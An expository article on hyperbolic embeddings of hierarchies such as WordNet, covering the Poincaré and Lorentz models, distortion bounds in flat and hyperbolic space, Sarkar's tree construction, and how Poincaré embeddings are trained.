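# Hyperbolic embeddings and the geometry of hierarchical concepts

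## What are hyperbolic space, a hierarchy and an embedding?

A hyperbolic embedding represents items such as words, species or web pages as points in hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature. Area and volume in this space grow exponentially with radius. They grow more slowly in flat (Euclidean) space, where doubling a disc's radius only quadruples its area. A branching tree also grows exponentially, since each level has a multiple of the nodes in the level above. Researchers have therefore proposed that hyperbolic space suits concepts that run from general to specific better than flat space does. The geometry dates from the nineteenth century. Network scientists applied it to routing messages across the internet in the late 2000s, and it spread through machine learning after Nickel and Kiela's *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (2017), which embedded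 tens of thousands of English noun concepts in as few as five hyperbolic dimensions.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the benefit of hyperbolic embeddings comes from the curvature. Flat space also has plenty of room if it has enough dimensions, and nearly every language model in use computes in flat space. Following the dispute requires a few terms, starting with "hierarchy", the structure that both kinds of space are supposed to represent.

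### Hierarchies and WordNet

The concepts organism, animal, bird and owl form a chain in which each one after the first is a kind of the one before it. Linguists call this "is a" relation hypernymy, and say that bird is a hypernym of owl. The relation runs one way, since bird is not a kind of owl, and it is transitive, so an owl is also an animal and an organism. Adding plant under organism, mammal under animal, robin under bird and dog under mammal turns the chain into a tree. Its root is organism, every other concept has exactly one parent, and exactly one path connects any two concepts.

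Real systems of concepts usually include concepts with more than one parent. A dog, for example, is both a canine and a domestic animal. A directed acyclic graph allows a concept to have several parents, but following links from child to parent never leads back to the starting concept.

The field's standard test case, WordNet, is of that looser sort. It is a lexical database of English that the psychologist George Miller and colleagues at Princeton University began in 1985. Its unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that together stand for one concept, such as "leaf, leafage, foliage" (Miller, 1995, *WordNet*). Version 3.0 has 82,115 noun synsets covering 117,798 distinct noun strings, according to the manual page that Ubuntu distributes, so the "82,115 nouns" that papers describe embedding are concepts, not words. Hypernymy links the synsets upwards to a single root, "entity".

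Miller called this arrangement hierarchical because a noun concept usually has only one hypernym. In *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, Koeva and Hristov (2023) found that 1,421 noun synsets in WordNet 3.0, under 2 percent, have two or more parents, and one has five. Some of the extra links are redundant. For example, WordNet places helium under both "chemical element" and "noble gas", though noble gases are already elements. Others mix what a thing is with what it is for, as when a spoon is classed as both cutlery and container. The 2 percent figure understates how far WordNet departs from a tree, because one of the exceptions is "person", which sits under both "organism" and "causal agent", so every concept below it has both as ancestors. *The Topology of WordNet* (2003) therefore treats the whole structure as a directed acyclic graph.

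NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, from the manual of a widely used Python toolkit, lists "canine" and "domestic animal" as the two parents of "dog". "Dog" is thirteen steps below the root through "canine", which leads up through "carnivore" and "mammal", but eight through "domestic animal". It is seven steps below "animal" by the first route and two by the second. Any method that assigns each concept a single depth has to decide how to handle such cases.

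Most experiments use WordNet's transitive closure, which pairs every concept with all its ancestors, not just its parents. Nickel and Kiela used 743,241 such pairs in 2017. In *Learning Continuous Hierarchies in the Lorentz Model of Hyperbolic Geometry* (2018), they reported 769,130 pairs for the same number of synsets, in a hierarchy 19 levels deep. Scores from the two papers are therefore not based on exactly the same data.

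### Embeddings and distortion

An embedding assigns each item a point in a space, represented by a list of numbers called coordinates. The aim is for the geometry of the points to reflect the relations among the items. For a tree, the natural relation to preserve is the tree metric, which defines the distance between two nodes as the number of edges on the path between them. In the small tree above, owl and bird are 1 apart, owl and robin are 2 apart (through bird), and owl and dog are 4 apart (through bird, animal and mammal).

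Distortion measures how badly an embedding bends these distances. Write d for distance in the tree and d′ for distance in the embedding. Then

distortion = (largest value of d′/d) × (largest value of d/d′),

that is, the largest factor by which the embedding stretches any distance times the largest factor by which it shrinks any. A perfect embedding scores 1. Enlarging the whole picture leaves the score alone, since the two factors cancel. It is a worst-case measure: one badly placed pair among millions is enough to spoil it.

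Even a small part of the taxonomy has distortion above 1 in flat space. Bird has three neighbours (animal, owl and robin), each at distance 1 from bird and 2 from the other two. To preserve these distances, bird would have to lie midway on a straight line between every pair of neighbours, which is impossible with three of them. The best arrangement spaces them at 120 degrees around bird, which leaves them √3, or about 1.73, apart. No distance stretches and the worst shrinkage is 2/√3, so the distortion is about 1.155. Adding more flat dimensions does not reduce it. The distortion grows for large trees, and *Hyperbolic Neural Networks* (Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann, 2018) cites the result that no number of flat dimensions can bring it arbitrarily close to 1 for every tree, while two hyperbolic dimensions can.

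Language models produce embeddings in a different way. A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table that holds one vector per token. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes these vectors, called token embeddings, as usually lying in flat space. The model's layers then revise each vector based on the surrounding text. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. "Bank" has one token embedding but different hidden states in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. These vectors are long. *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph* (Bansal and Benton, 2021) gives 50 to 300 dimensions for GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, and 768 for the base version of BERT, an early transformer language model. Neither was trained to match a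 taxonomy, so we have to measure whether their distances follow one.

### Negative curvature as growth

The easiest way to detect curvature from inside a surface is to draw a circle and measure round it. On a flat sheet the circumference is 2πr. On a sphere it comes out shorter, because the surface closes in on itself. On a negatively curved surface, such as a saddle or the frilled edge of a lettuce leaf, it comes out longer. Hyperbolic space has the same negative curvature at every point and in every direction. With curvature −1, the standard choice, a circle of radius r has circumference

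2π sinh r, where sinh r = (eʳ − e⁻ʳ)/2.

For small r this is almost 2πr. At radius 10, the flat circle has a circumference of 62.8 and the hyperbolic one about 69,000. Each further unit of radius multiplies the hyperbolic circumference by e, about 2.72.

A binary tree, in which every node has two children, has 1,024 nodes at level 10 and just over a million at level 20. Suppose the root is drawn in the middle and level ℓ is spread around a circle of radius ℓ. In the flat plane, each node gets 0.06 of a unit of circumference at level 10 and about 0.0001 at level 20, so the leaves inevitably pile up on each other. In the hyperbolic plane, each node gets 68 units at level 10 and some 1,450 at level 20. Nickel and Kiela make the argument for a tree in which every node has b + 1 neighbours. Level ℓ then has (b + 1)b^(ℓ−1) nodes, and circles in the hyperbolic plane whose radius grows in proportion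 to ℓ can hold them all. Spacing the levels ln b apart is enough to keep the room per node roughly constant.

The area of a hyperbolic disc is also distributed in a tree-like way, with much of it near the edge. A disc of radius r has area 2π(cosh r − 1), where cosh r = (eʳ + e⁻ʳ)/2. At radius 10, about 63 percent of that area lies within one unit of the edge, compared with 19 percent for a flat disc. Similarly, just over half of the nodes in a binary tree of ten levels are leaves.

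The volume of an n-dimensional hyperbolic ball of radius r grows in proportion to e^((n−1)r), which *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) derives by integrating sinh^(n−1). A flat ball's volume grows as rⁿ. Adding flat dimensions raises the power, and a high enough power can provide much of the room that a tree of limited depth needs, so comparisons of the two geometries depend heavily on the number of dimensions.

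### Two sets of coordinates

Computing with hyperbolic space requires coordinates, but every flat chart of the space distorts scale, as every flat map of the globe does. Ganea and colleagues count five standard models, all of which describe the same space. Machine learning mostly uses two of them.

The Poincaré ball draws the whole of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1. Writing ‖x‖ for the ordinary length of x, its norm, the distance between two points is

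d(x, y) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)) ),

where arcosh is the inverse of cosh. As either point nears the edge, its factor in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the distance grows without limit. The edge itself is not part of the space. The model is conformal, which means that angles in the drawing are true angles; lengths are off by a factor of 2/(1 − ‖x‖²), which is 2 at the centre and about 1,000 at norm 0.999.

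The distance from the centre to a point x simplifies to ln((1 + ‖x‖)/(1 − ‖x‖)). The table gives this distance for three norms, along with the distance between two points of each norm that lie in perpendicular directions from the centre.

| Norm in the ball | Distance from centre | Distance between the two points | Length of the detour through the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 5.20 | 5.89 |
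| 0.99 | 5.29 | 9.89 | 10.59 |
| 0.999 | 7.60 | 14.51 | 15.20 |

The last two points in the second column differ by less than 0.01 in norm, but their hyperbolic distances from the center differ by 2.3. The two right-hand columns matter more for hierarchy. In flat space, the straight line between two points equally far from the center in perpendicular directions is 29 percent shorter than the route through the center, at any radius. In hyperbolic space, the shortest path saves about 0.69 however far out the points are, so the saving becomes a smaller share of the trip as the radius grows. The shortest route between points far from the center in different directions is therefore nearly the route through the center, much as the only route between owl and dog in the tree goes through animal.

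The shortest route between two points is a geodesic, the counterpart of a straight line. In the ball, geodesics are the diameters and the arcs of circles that meet the edge at right angles. The arcs bend towards the centre.

The Lorentz model uses one coordinate more. It places n-dimensional hyperbolic space on a bowl-shaped surface, one sheet of a hyperboloid, in n + 1 dimensions. A point is x = (x₀, x₁, …, xₙ), with x₀ known as the time coordinate because the same algebra appears in special relativity. In place of the dot product it has

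⟨x, y⟩ = −x₀y₀ + x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ,

and the surface consists of the points with ⟨x, x⟩ = −1 and x₀ > 0. The time coordinate is therefore no free choice: it equals √(1 + x₁² + … + xₙ²). Distance takes a shorter form than in the ball:

d(x, y) = arcosh(−⟨x, y⟩).

Dividing the space coordinates of a point on the bowl by x₀ + 1 gives the corresponding point in the ball. In the other direction, a point x in the ball corresponds to the point on the bowl with time coordinate (1 + ‖x‖²)/(1 − ‖x‖²) and space coordinates 2x/(1 − ‖x‖²). The points at norms 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 have time coordinates 9.5, 99.5 and 999.5, and the arcosh of these is again 2.94, 5.29 and 7.60.

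Points can be converted exactly between the Lorentz model and the Poincaré disc, so researchers can use whichever is more convenient. In 2018, Nickel and Kiela trained in the Lorentz model, where geodesics have a simple closed form and computing distances doesn't require dividing by numbers close to zero. They then converted the results to the Poincaré disc to draw them.

### The curvature parameter and the dimensionless radius

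Curvature need not be −1. With a positive number c as curvature parameter, the space has curvature −c, the Poincaré ball has radius 1/√c, and the distance becomes, in the form that *HyperANFIS* (2026) uses,

d(x, y) = (1/√c) arcosh( 1 + 2c‖x − y‖² / ((1 − c‖x‖²)(1 − c‖y‖²)) ).

In the Lorentz model, the condition becomes ⟨x, x⟩ = −1/c and the distance becomes (1/√c) arcosh(−c⟨x, y⟩). *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) gives the conversion for any c, in which a point x in the Poincaré ball has space coordinates 2x/(1 − c‖x‖²) on the hyperboloid, along the same ray as x. Some papers report the curvature K = −c instead of c, and Patil and colleagues use a radius r with K = −1/r², so a larger r means a flatter space.

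The value of c alone does little to determine how far the geometry departs from flat space because, as Ganea and colleagues note, any c > 0 reduces to the case c = 1 by rescaling. The departure depends on the dimensionless radius, which is a point's distance from the origin multiplied by √c. For any c, the circumference of a circle with dimensionless radius ρ is sinh(ρ)/ρ times that of a flat circle with the same radius. The hyperbolic circle is 0.17 percent longer at ρ = 0.1, about 18 percent longer at ρ = 1, 15 times as long at ρ = 5 and about 1,100 times as long at ρ = 10.

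Suppose c = 0.01, so that the ball has radius 10. A point at norm 9 has dimensionless radius 2.94, the same as a point at norm 0.9 in the unit ball, because the larger ball is the unit ball scaled up tenfold. A point at norm 0.9 in the larger ball has dimensionless radius 0.18, and a circle of that radius has a circumference only half a percent larger than in flat space. If all of a network's points lie at that norm, its geometry is flat for practical purposes. To tell whether a network's geometry is noticeably hyperbolic, a reader therefore needs to know how far out the points lie as well as the value of c.

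### Moving between flat and curved

Vector addition and matrix multiplication have no direct meaning on a curved space. For example, the sum of two points on the hyperboloid is generally not on the hyperboloid. The usual remedy is to use a tangent space, which exists at every point of the curved space and is the flat space that best approximates it near that point, as a sheet of card resting on a globe approximates the surface around the point where they touch.

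The exponential map takes a tangent vector and walks from the point of contact along the geodesic in that direction, for a distance equal to the vector's length as the curved space measures it. The logarithmic map does the reverse: given a destination, it returns the tangent vector that leads there. At a point x of the Lorentz model with c = 1, tangent vectors are those v with ⟨x, v⟩ = 0, and the exponential map is

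exp_x(v) = cosh(‖v‖) x + sinh(‖v‖) v/‖v‖,

with the length ‖v‖ taken from the Lorentz product. Training uses this directly. Nickel and Kiela compute at each step the tangent direction in which the error falls fastest, and let the exponential map carry the point that way without leaving the surface.

At the centre of the Poincaré ball, the formulas of Ganea and colleagues are

exp₀(v) = tanh(√c‖v‖) v/(√c‖v‖) and log₀(y) = artanh(√c‖y‖) y/(√c‖y‖).

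The tanh squeezes a vector of any length into the ball. Because the ball's metric doubles lengths at the centre, with c = 1 a vector of length 1 goes to norm 0.76, a distance of 2 from the centre. *HyperANFIS* uses tanh(‖v‖/2) instead of tanh(‖v‖), which sends the same vector to norm 0.46 and distance 1, in agreement with the Lorentz model. For the Lorentz version at any curvature, *Fully Hyperbolic Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2023) gives a time coordinate of cosh(√c a)/√c for a vector of length a. Apart from the overall scale, this again depends on the dimensionless radius √c a. Two papers that apply "the exponential map" to identical vectors may therefore place them at radii that differ by a factor of two, and at large radius, doubling the radius squares the amount of room.

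The exponential map also changes the distances between points. Two tangent vectors at right angles, each of length 7.60, have tips 10.75 apart in the flat tangent space. After the map, in the convention that preserves radial distances, the two points are 14.51 apart. Mapping vectors from an ordinary language model into hyperbolic space this way therefore alters the relations among them, and some of the result's tree-like appearance may come from the map.

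### Radius as specificity, angle as topic

Distance from the origin in a hyperbolic embedding is usually read as specificity, and direction as subject matter. General concepts belong near the centre and specific ones near the edge, with birds in one sector and musical instruments in another. Nickel and Kiela motivate the link between distance and specificity with the distance formula, under which a root at the origin is fairly close to everything, while leaves near the edge can be far from one another. In 2018 they used this idea to recover hierarchies from plain similarity scores. Their method assumes that related concepts are more similar than unrelated ones, and that a general concept is similar to more things than a specific one is. An embedding that keeps the order of similarities should then place general concepts towards the middle, where they can be near many others, so the norm of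 a point can serve as a measure of generality.

The interpretation of angles follows from how circles grow with radius. Two points at norm 0.999 are each 7.60 from the origin. If their directions differ by one degree, they are 5.7 apart, whereas in flat space points at the same radius would be 0.13 apart. A narrow sector therefore has room for a whole subtree with its branches well separated.

This layout is a design idea that the geometry does not guarantee. Hyperbolic space looks the same from every point, so an entire embedding can be shifted to put owl at the origin without changing any distance. An objective that depends only on distances, as Nickel and Kiela's does for WordNet, gives the shifted copy the same score. The root ends up near the middle because training starts every point close to the origin and the data spread out around it. A concept with several parents also has no obvious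 place. The dog's two routes to the root imply two different radii, and domestic animals and canines may lie in different sectors.

Radius can also reflect word frequency rather than specificity, since general words tend to be common. Patil and colleagues report that in ordinary language models, frequent, abstract tokens cluster near the origin while rare, specific ones lie farther out. That pattern alone doesn't show whether radius follows meaning or frequency. Separating the two requires word pairs in which the more specific word is also the more common one. For example, "dog" is more specific than "canine" but far more common.

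## How faithfully can a tree be drawn in Euclidean and in hyperbolic space?

Bird and its three neighbours (animal, owl and robin) form a star with three leaves. This is the smallest tree that cannot be drawn in Euclidean space with all its distances preserved, and it already has most of the problems that occur in larger trees.

### The star with three leaves

The star's minimum distortion of 2/√3, about 1.155, in flat space of any dimension has a short proof. Put bird at the origin and let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the positions of its neighbours, none of them further out than L. The squared distances between the three pairs of neighbours add up to

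3(‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖² + ‖v₃‖²) − ‖v₁ + v₂ + v₃‖²,

which is at most 9L². So some pair is no more than √3 L apart, where an exact copy would have them 2L apart. The same sum for a star with k leaves gives a minimum distortion of √(2(k − 1)/k). That stays below √2 however many leaves there are, although reaching it takes k − 1 dimensions.

Now put the three leaves in the hyperbolic plane, at radius r and 120 degrees apart. Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, give the hyperbolic law of cosines, and from it the distance b between two leaves satisfies

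cosh b = cosh² r + ½ sinh² r.

At r = 1 the leaves are 1.79 apart instead of 2, a distortion of about 1.12. At r = 5 they are 9.71 apart instead of 10, a distortion of 1.03, and at r = 10 they are 19.71 apart instead of 20, a distortion of 1.015. The shortfall approaches ln(4/3), or about 0.288, while the distance keeps growing. For two directions at an angle θ, the shortfall never exceeds 2 ln(1/sin(θ/2)), which is about 9.5 even for an angle of one degree.

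The shortfall stops growing because the shortest path bends towards the centre. Walking through 120 degrees at a constant radius of 10 would cover about 23,000 units. Each unit moved inward adds two units to the trip, one on the way in and one on the way out, but divides the sideways part by roughly e. Moving further inward therefore shortens the trip until the sideways part is short. The geodesic between the two leaves comes within 0.55 of the centre, whereas the straight line between two such points in the flat plane stays at least 5 away. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, point out that the same happens at any angle, however small, once the points are far enough out.

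The match is never perfect at a finite radius. Katsman and Gilbert (2024), in *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning*, draw this star in both planes and describe the hyperbolic drawing as preserving all distances. Preserving them exactly would require bird to lie on all three geodesics between its neighbours, which is impossible in both hyperbolic and flat space. Lengthening the edges can make the error as small as one likes in hyperbolic space, but not in flat space, where doubling every edge also doubles every other distance and leaves the distortion unchanged.

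### Sarkar's construction

Sarkar (2011), in *Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane*, turned this into a method that embeds any finite tree without training. De Sa and colleagues give the following version for the Poincaré disc.

1. Choose a length τ and make every edge of the tree that long.
2. Put the root at the centre of the disc and its children at hyperbolic distance τ, in evenly spaced directions.
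3. Pick a node that already has a place but whose children do not. Reflect the disc so that this node moves to the centre. The reflection changes no hyperbolic distance.
4. The node's parent now lies in some direction at distance τ. Divide the full circle evenly among the node's neighbours, keep the parent's direction for the parent, and put the children at distance τ in the others.
5. Reflect everything back, and repeat from step 3 until every node has a place.

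Moving each node to the centre lets the same recipe work for every node. With the root at the centre, a node at level 10 has only a sliver of the disc for its descendants. Hyperbolic space looks the same from every point, so moving that node to the centre gives it a full circle of directions.

Sarkar's proof that the distortion is near 1 has two parts. The first part surrounds each edge with a cone, a wedge of directions with its tip at one end of the edge. If the edges are long enough, the part of the tree beyond an edge stays inside that edge's cone, and there are gaps between the cones at each node. A path through the tree therefore makes a wide turn at every node it passes, even when its two ends are far away.

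The second part is a routine calculation. By the bound on the shortfall, cutting a corner at one node shortens the path by at most a constant ν, which depends on the gap between cones but not on edge length. Suppose every edge is longer than ν(1 + ε)/ε. Each cut corner then shortens the path by at most a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of an edge, so the hyperbolic distance between any two nodes is at least 1/(1 + ε) of the path length between them. By the triangle inequality, it is also at most the path length. The distortion in two dimensions is therefore at most 1 + ε, regardless of the number of nodes. The embedding preserves the length of each edge exactly, and Sarkar's version also handles trees with edges of different lengths.

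De Sa and colleagues give a sufficient edge length of

τ = ((1 + ε)/ε) · 2 ln(2D/π),

where D is the largest number of neighbours that any node has. For a binary tree (D = 3) and a distortion of 1.1, τ is about 14.2. With up to 100 neighbours per node it rises to about 91. Beyond that, each doubling of D adds only about 15, because τ grows with the logarithm of D. Lengthening the edges is the same as raising the curvature: edges of length 14.2 at c = 1 correspond to edges of length 1 at c of about 200. The leaves of a ten-level binary tree end up 142 from the centre, so their norms in the disc differ from 1 by less than 10⁻⁶¹, far beyond what ordinary computer numbers can record.

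The guarantee covers only trees. For other graphs, De Sa and colleagues first approximate the graph by a tree and then embed the tree in hyperbolic space, which does not correct errors from the first step. For example, turning a ring of six nodes into a tree by cutting one link leaves two former neighbours five steps apart. WordNet contains rings wherever a concept, such as dog, has two parents.

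### Flat space with unlimited dimensions

A single star can be drawn in Euclidean space with distortion at most √2, given enough dimensions. A deep tree must be distorted more, because it contains stars at every scale, with arms of length 1, 2, 4 and so on. Bourgain proved in *The Metrical Interpretation of Superreflexivity in Banach Spaces* (1986) that the distortion of a complete binary tree of height h in Euclidean space is at least of order √(log h), even with infinitely many dimensions.

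*Yet another short proof of Bourgain's distorsion estimate* (Kloeckner, 2013) has perhaps the easiest argument to follow. Suppose a drawing of a binary tree of height h in Euclidean space shrinks no distance and stretches none by more than a factor of D. Take a node, one of its children and that child's two children. If both grandchildren were almost 2D from the node, they would both lie close to the line from the node through the child, and so too close to each other. At least one of them is therefore no further than 2(D − K/D) from the node, for some fixed constant K. The same is true on the node's other side. Keeping one such grandchild on each side, repeating the choice from each of them, and discarding all other nodes leaves a binary tree of half the height, with a maximum stretch of D − K/D. The height can be halved about log₂ h times, each round reduces the maximum stretch by at least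 K/D, and the stretch can never fall below 1. So D² must be at least of order log h.

Linial and Saks (2003), in *The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees*, reach the same bound by averaging over all the three-armed stars in the tree. A path of h steps in Euclidean space cannot bend sharply at every scale, so at some scale two branches both continue nearly straight from their common stem, and their ends nearly meet.

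The bound is right up to a constant, since Bourgain also gave a drawing that attains it. Every node gets an axis of its own. A node's coordinate is 1 on its own axis, √2 on its parent's, √3 on its grandparent's, and so on up to the root. Two nodes on the same level whose nearest common ancestor is m levels up are then √(m(m + 1)) apart. The tree distance is 2m, so no such distance shrinks by more than a factor of 2. Only the steps between parent and child suffer from depth: their squared length grows like a quarter of ln h. (If squared distances may stand for tree distances, a coordinate of 1 on every ancestor's axis is already exact.)

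Bourgain's drawing works for any number of children per node. In a tree with 19 levels, the depth of WordNet's noun hierarchy, the longest edge is about 1.32, so the total distortion is below 2.7 however wide the tree is. But the drawing uses as many dimensions as there are nodes.

Matoušek proved that any tree with n nodes, even a lopsided one with very long branches, can be drawn in Euclidean space with distortion of order at most √(log log n). For a complete binary tree this agrees with Bourgain's bound, because the height is about log₂ n. *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (2026) extends the rate to a class of tree-like hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two nodes, and proves both the upper and the lower bound.

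These functions grow without bound, but extremely slowly. Ignoring constants, √(ln ln n) is about 1.56 for WordNet's 82,115 nouns and 2.28 for 10⁸⁰ nodes. The constants weaken the lower bound further at realistic sizes. Kloeckner calculates its leading term as √(log₂ h)/(2√2), which exceeds the 1.155 of a single star only at a height of about 1,600 levels. For a 19-level tree the term is 0.73, which rules out nothing because distortion is always at least 1. The theorem does separate the two geometries, but it provides almost no useful bound for a taxonomy of ordinary depth.

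Machine-learning papers sometimes greatly overstate the gap. *Robust Large-Margin Learning in Hyperbolic Space* (2020) gives a lower bound of order log n on the distortion of trees in Euclidean space of any dimension, which would be 11.3 for WordNet. This contradicts Matoušek's theorem. The rate log n is correct for finite metric spaces in general, as Linial, Magen and Saks explain in *Low distortion euclidean embeddings of trees*, but trees are much easier to embed. Their paper gives an upper bound of order log log n for trees, which is weaker than Matoušek's but far below log n.

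Breadth and length alone do not prevent a tree from having a copy of finite distortion in infinite-dimensional flat space. According to *Trees and Markov convexity* (2007), an infinite tree has such a copy unless it contains arbitrarily large complete binary trees, or close copies of them. Bourgain's theorem also settled a question of the geometer Mikhail Gromov about the hyperbolic plane. The plane contains near-exact copies of all binary trees, so it has no copy of bounded distortion in flat space of any dimension.

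### Flat space with a fixed number of dimensions

Practical embeddings have a fixed number of dimensions, and here the simple star becomes a hard case. Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues (2003), in *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees*, cite a volume argument that takes only a few lines. Draw a star with n − 1 leaves in d dimensions without shrinking any distance, and let D be the length of the longest edge. The leaves are at least 2 apart, so balls of radius 1 around them do not overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius D + 1 around the centre. Comparing volumes gives n − 1 ≤ (D + 1)ᵈ, and therefore

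D ≥ (n − 1)^(1/d) − 1.

For a star the size of WordNet, the distortion is therefore at least 285 in the plane, 8.6 in five dimensions and 2.1 in ten. From 17 dimensions on, the bound is below 1 and rules nothing out. The threshold is log₂ n, the number of dimensions at which doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by n. Crowding is thus severe in two dimensions and mild in ten, and for a tree of this size the volume argument gives no evidence of crowding at the widths language models use.

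The known upper bounds are close to the lower bounds. *Embedding tree metrics into low-dimensional Euclidean spaces* (2000), by Gupta, shows how to draw any tree with L leaves in d dimensions with distortion of order L^(1/(d−1)), up to logarithmic factors. In the plane, this bound can be of order n for a tree with n vertices. Babilon and colleagues improved it to order √n for trees whose edges all have length 1.

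| Space | Dimensions | Order of the worst distortion over trees with n nodes | Value for n = 82,115, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 | √n (edges of length 1) | 287 |
| Flat | 5 | between n^(1/5) and n^(1/4) | 9.6 to 17 |
| Flat | 10 | between n^(1/10) and n^(1/9) | 3.1 to 3.5 |
| Flat | unlimited | √(log log n) | 1.56 |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 1 + ε, for any ε above 0 | as close to 1 as desired |

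These limits also apply to neural networks, because a network's outputs are points in a space like any others. Kratsios, Hong and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2023) state in *Capacity Bounds for Hyperbolic Neural Network Representations of Latent Tree Structures* that no ordinary network, of any depth or width, can map a tree with L > 2ᵈ leaves into d-dimensional Euclidean space with distortion below order L^(1/d).

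The bound holds for stars and other crowded trees, but not for every such tree. A comb, which is a chain of nodes with one leaf hanging from each, has distortion 3 when drawn in the plane in the obvious way, however long it is. The bound therefore describes the worst case, and how much it matters for a given taxonomy depends on the taxonomy's shape.

### From distortion to learning

In *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning*, Rawal and Vishwanath (2026) try to connect high distortion to a separate matter, the difficulty of learning. Their tree has depth R and m branches at each node, hence about mᴿ leaves. A hidden path runs from the root to a leaf. Each training example uses a random depth i and a random leaf below the node that the path reaches just before depth i. The label records whether that leaf follows the hidden path at the next fork, but it is flipped with a fixed probability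 below one half. The learner sees the leaf's position in the embedding, the depth and the label.

For Euclidean space, Rawal and Vishwanath assume that all leaves lie in a k-dimensional ball of fixed radius B. Halfway down, the tree has about m^(R/2) separate subtrees. The ball can hold only a limited number of well-separated points, so some two leaves from different subtrees must lie within about B·m^(−R/(2k)) of each other, although they are at least of order R apart in the tree. A predictor that gives these two leaves opposite labels must have a slope between them that grows exponentially in R/k. Training methods usually penalise such steep predictors. A learner restricted to moderate slopes gets some simple hierarchical distinctions wrong, and one that searches among all functions steep enough to get them right needs exponentially many examples.

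In hyperbolic space, Sarkar's construction keeps the branches at each fork well apart, so a predictor with a gentle slope can choose between them. About mR log m examples are then enough, up to a slightly larger logarithm and factors for noise and accuracy. Every representation needs at least on the order of mR log m examples.

The theorem depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that k, the number of dimensions, is small. For a tree with 82,115 leaves, and leaving out a constant, the gap between the colliding leaves is 6 percent of B in two dimensions, 57 percent in ten and 98 percent in 300. In 300 dimensions there is practically no collision, so the predictor doesn't need to be steep. Rawal and Vishwanath present the theorem as an account of when flat models need more dimensions.

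The other is that the two results concern different learners. The exponential data requirement in flat space applies to a learner that considers every function up to a given slope. The count of mR log m comes from a much more specialised method, which sorts the examples by depth and branch and picks the branch with the largest share of positive labels. This method never uses distances, so given the same matching of points to leaves, it would work just as well on a flat embedding in which no two leaves coincide. The theorem therefore shows that smooth predictors fail in low-dimensional flat space, but not that the same learner needs exponentially more data there than in hyperbolic space.

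Rawal and Vishwanath also prove a limit that applies in both Euclidean and hyperbolic space. If a model's predictions are linear combinations of k features, they can capture on average only about k/N of the independent distinctions between branches in a tree with N leaves.

### Worst-case distortion and trained models

Many tasks do not depend on the few worst pairs that determine distortion. In Bourgain's drawing, distances across a level stay within a fixed factor at any depth, and only short steps up and down are distorted more. De Sa and colleagues therefore also define an average distortion, which is the mean relative error over all pairs, and a score for how reliably each node's neighbours are the points nearest to it. Sarkar's construction places neighbours correctly as soon as the cones fit. Only accurate distances between distant nodes require the very long edges, so a system that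 only has to find a concept's parents does not need them.

Proving that a good embedding exists does not show that training will find it. Kratsios and colleagues prove that a hyperbolic network of moderate size can embed any given tree with distortion as close to 1 as desired, but the network in the proof memorises a Sarkar-style layout node by node. The proof involves no training and gives no guarantee about concepts outside the tree. They also trained networks on trees of 1,000 to 4,000 nodes, using each node's coordinates in a flat drawing of the tree as input. The hyperbolic networks predicted tree distances with less error than ordinary ones in every configuration, but all the configurations had two to eight output dimensions, the range in which flat space is at its greatest disadvantage according to the volume argument.

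Katsman and Gilbert raise a more basic objection to applying these theorems to models that learn from graphs. Sarkar's theorem is about the positions of nodes, but many hyperbolic graph models start from each node's features, such as the words in a document, and send them into hyperbolic space with the exponential map. If those features do not reflect the node's place in the tree, there is no reason to expect a better model just because the tree could be embedded with low distortion.

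## How are taxonomies placed in hyperbolic space, and how well does it work?

Researchers place taxonomies in hyperbolic space by training or by direct construction. Training starts from random positions and improves them step by step. Direct construction, such as Sarkar's method, computes each position from the tree. Nickel and Kiela used training for their 2017 embeddings of WordNet, which they called Poincaré embeddings after the Poincaré ball that contains the points.

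### Training a Poincaré embedding

The training data are the 743,241 pairs (u, v) in WordNet's transitive closure, where v is an ancestor of u.

1. Place all 82,115 concepts next to the centre of the ball, with random coordinates between −0.001 and 0.001.
2. Take a pair, such as owl and bird, and draw ten negatives, which are random concepts that are not ancestors of owl.
3. Compute the loss for the pair, which is small if owl is much closer to bird than to the negatives.
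4. For each point involved, find the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Multiply it by the learning rate and by (1 − ‖θ‖²)²/4, where θ is the point's position, and move the point that far the opposite way.
5. If a point has left the ball, put it back just inside, at norm 0.99999.
6. Go through all the pairs many times. For the first ten passes, the burn-in phase, use a tenth of the normal learning rate.

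The loss for one pair is

−log( e^(−d(u, v)) / Σ e^(−d(u, v′)) ),

where v′ runs over v and the ten negatives. (The formula printed in 2017 omits the minus sign and has u in the sum instead of v, which the 2018 paper changes.) If all eleven concepts are equally far from owl, the loss is ln 11, or 2.40. With bird at distance 1 and the negatives at distance 5 it is 0.17, and with the negatives at distance 8 it is 0.009. Moving them further away gains almost nothing. Nickel and Kiela intended this, because concepts in separate subtrees may still be fairly close relatives.

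The order of u and v in a pair affects the loss because of how Nickel and Kiela define negatives. The data contain (owl, bird) but not (bird, owl), so owl can serve as a negative for bird. The loss therefore favours placing a concept closer to its ancestors than to its descendants. Nickel and Kiela, however, argue that swapping u and v in any pair would leave the embedding unchanged, because distance is symmetric.

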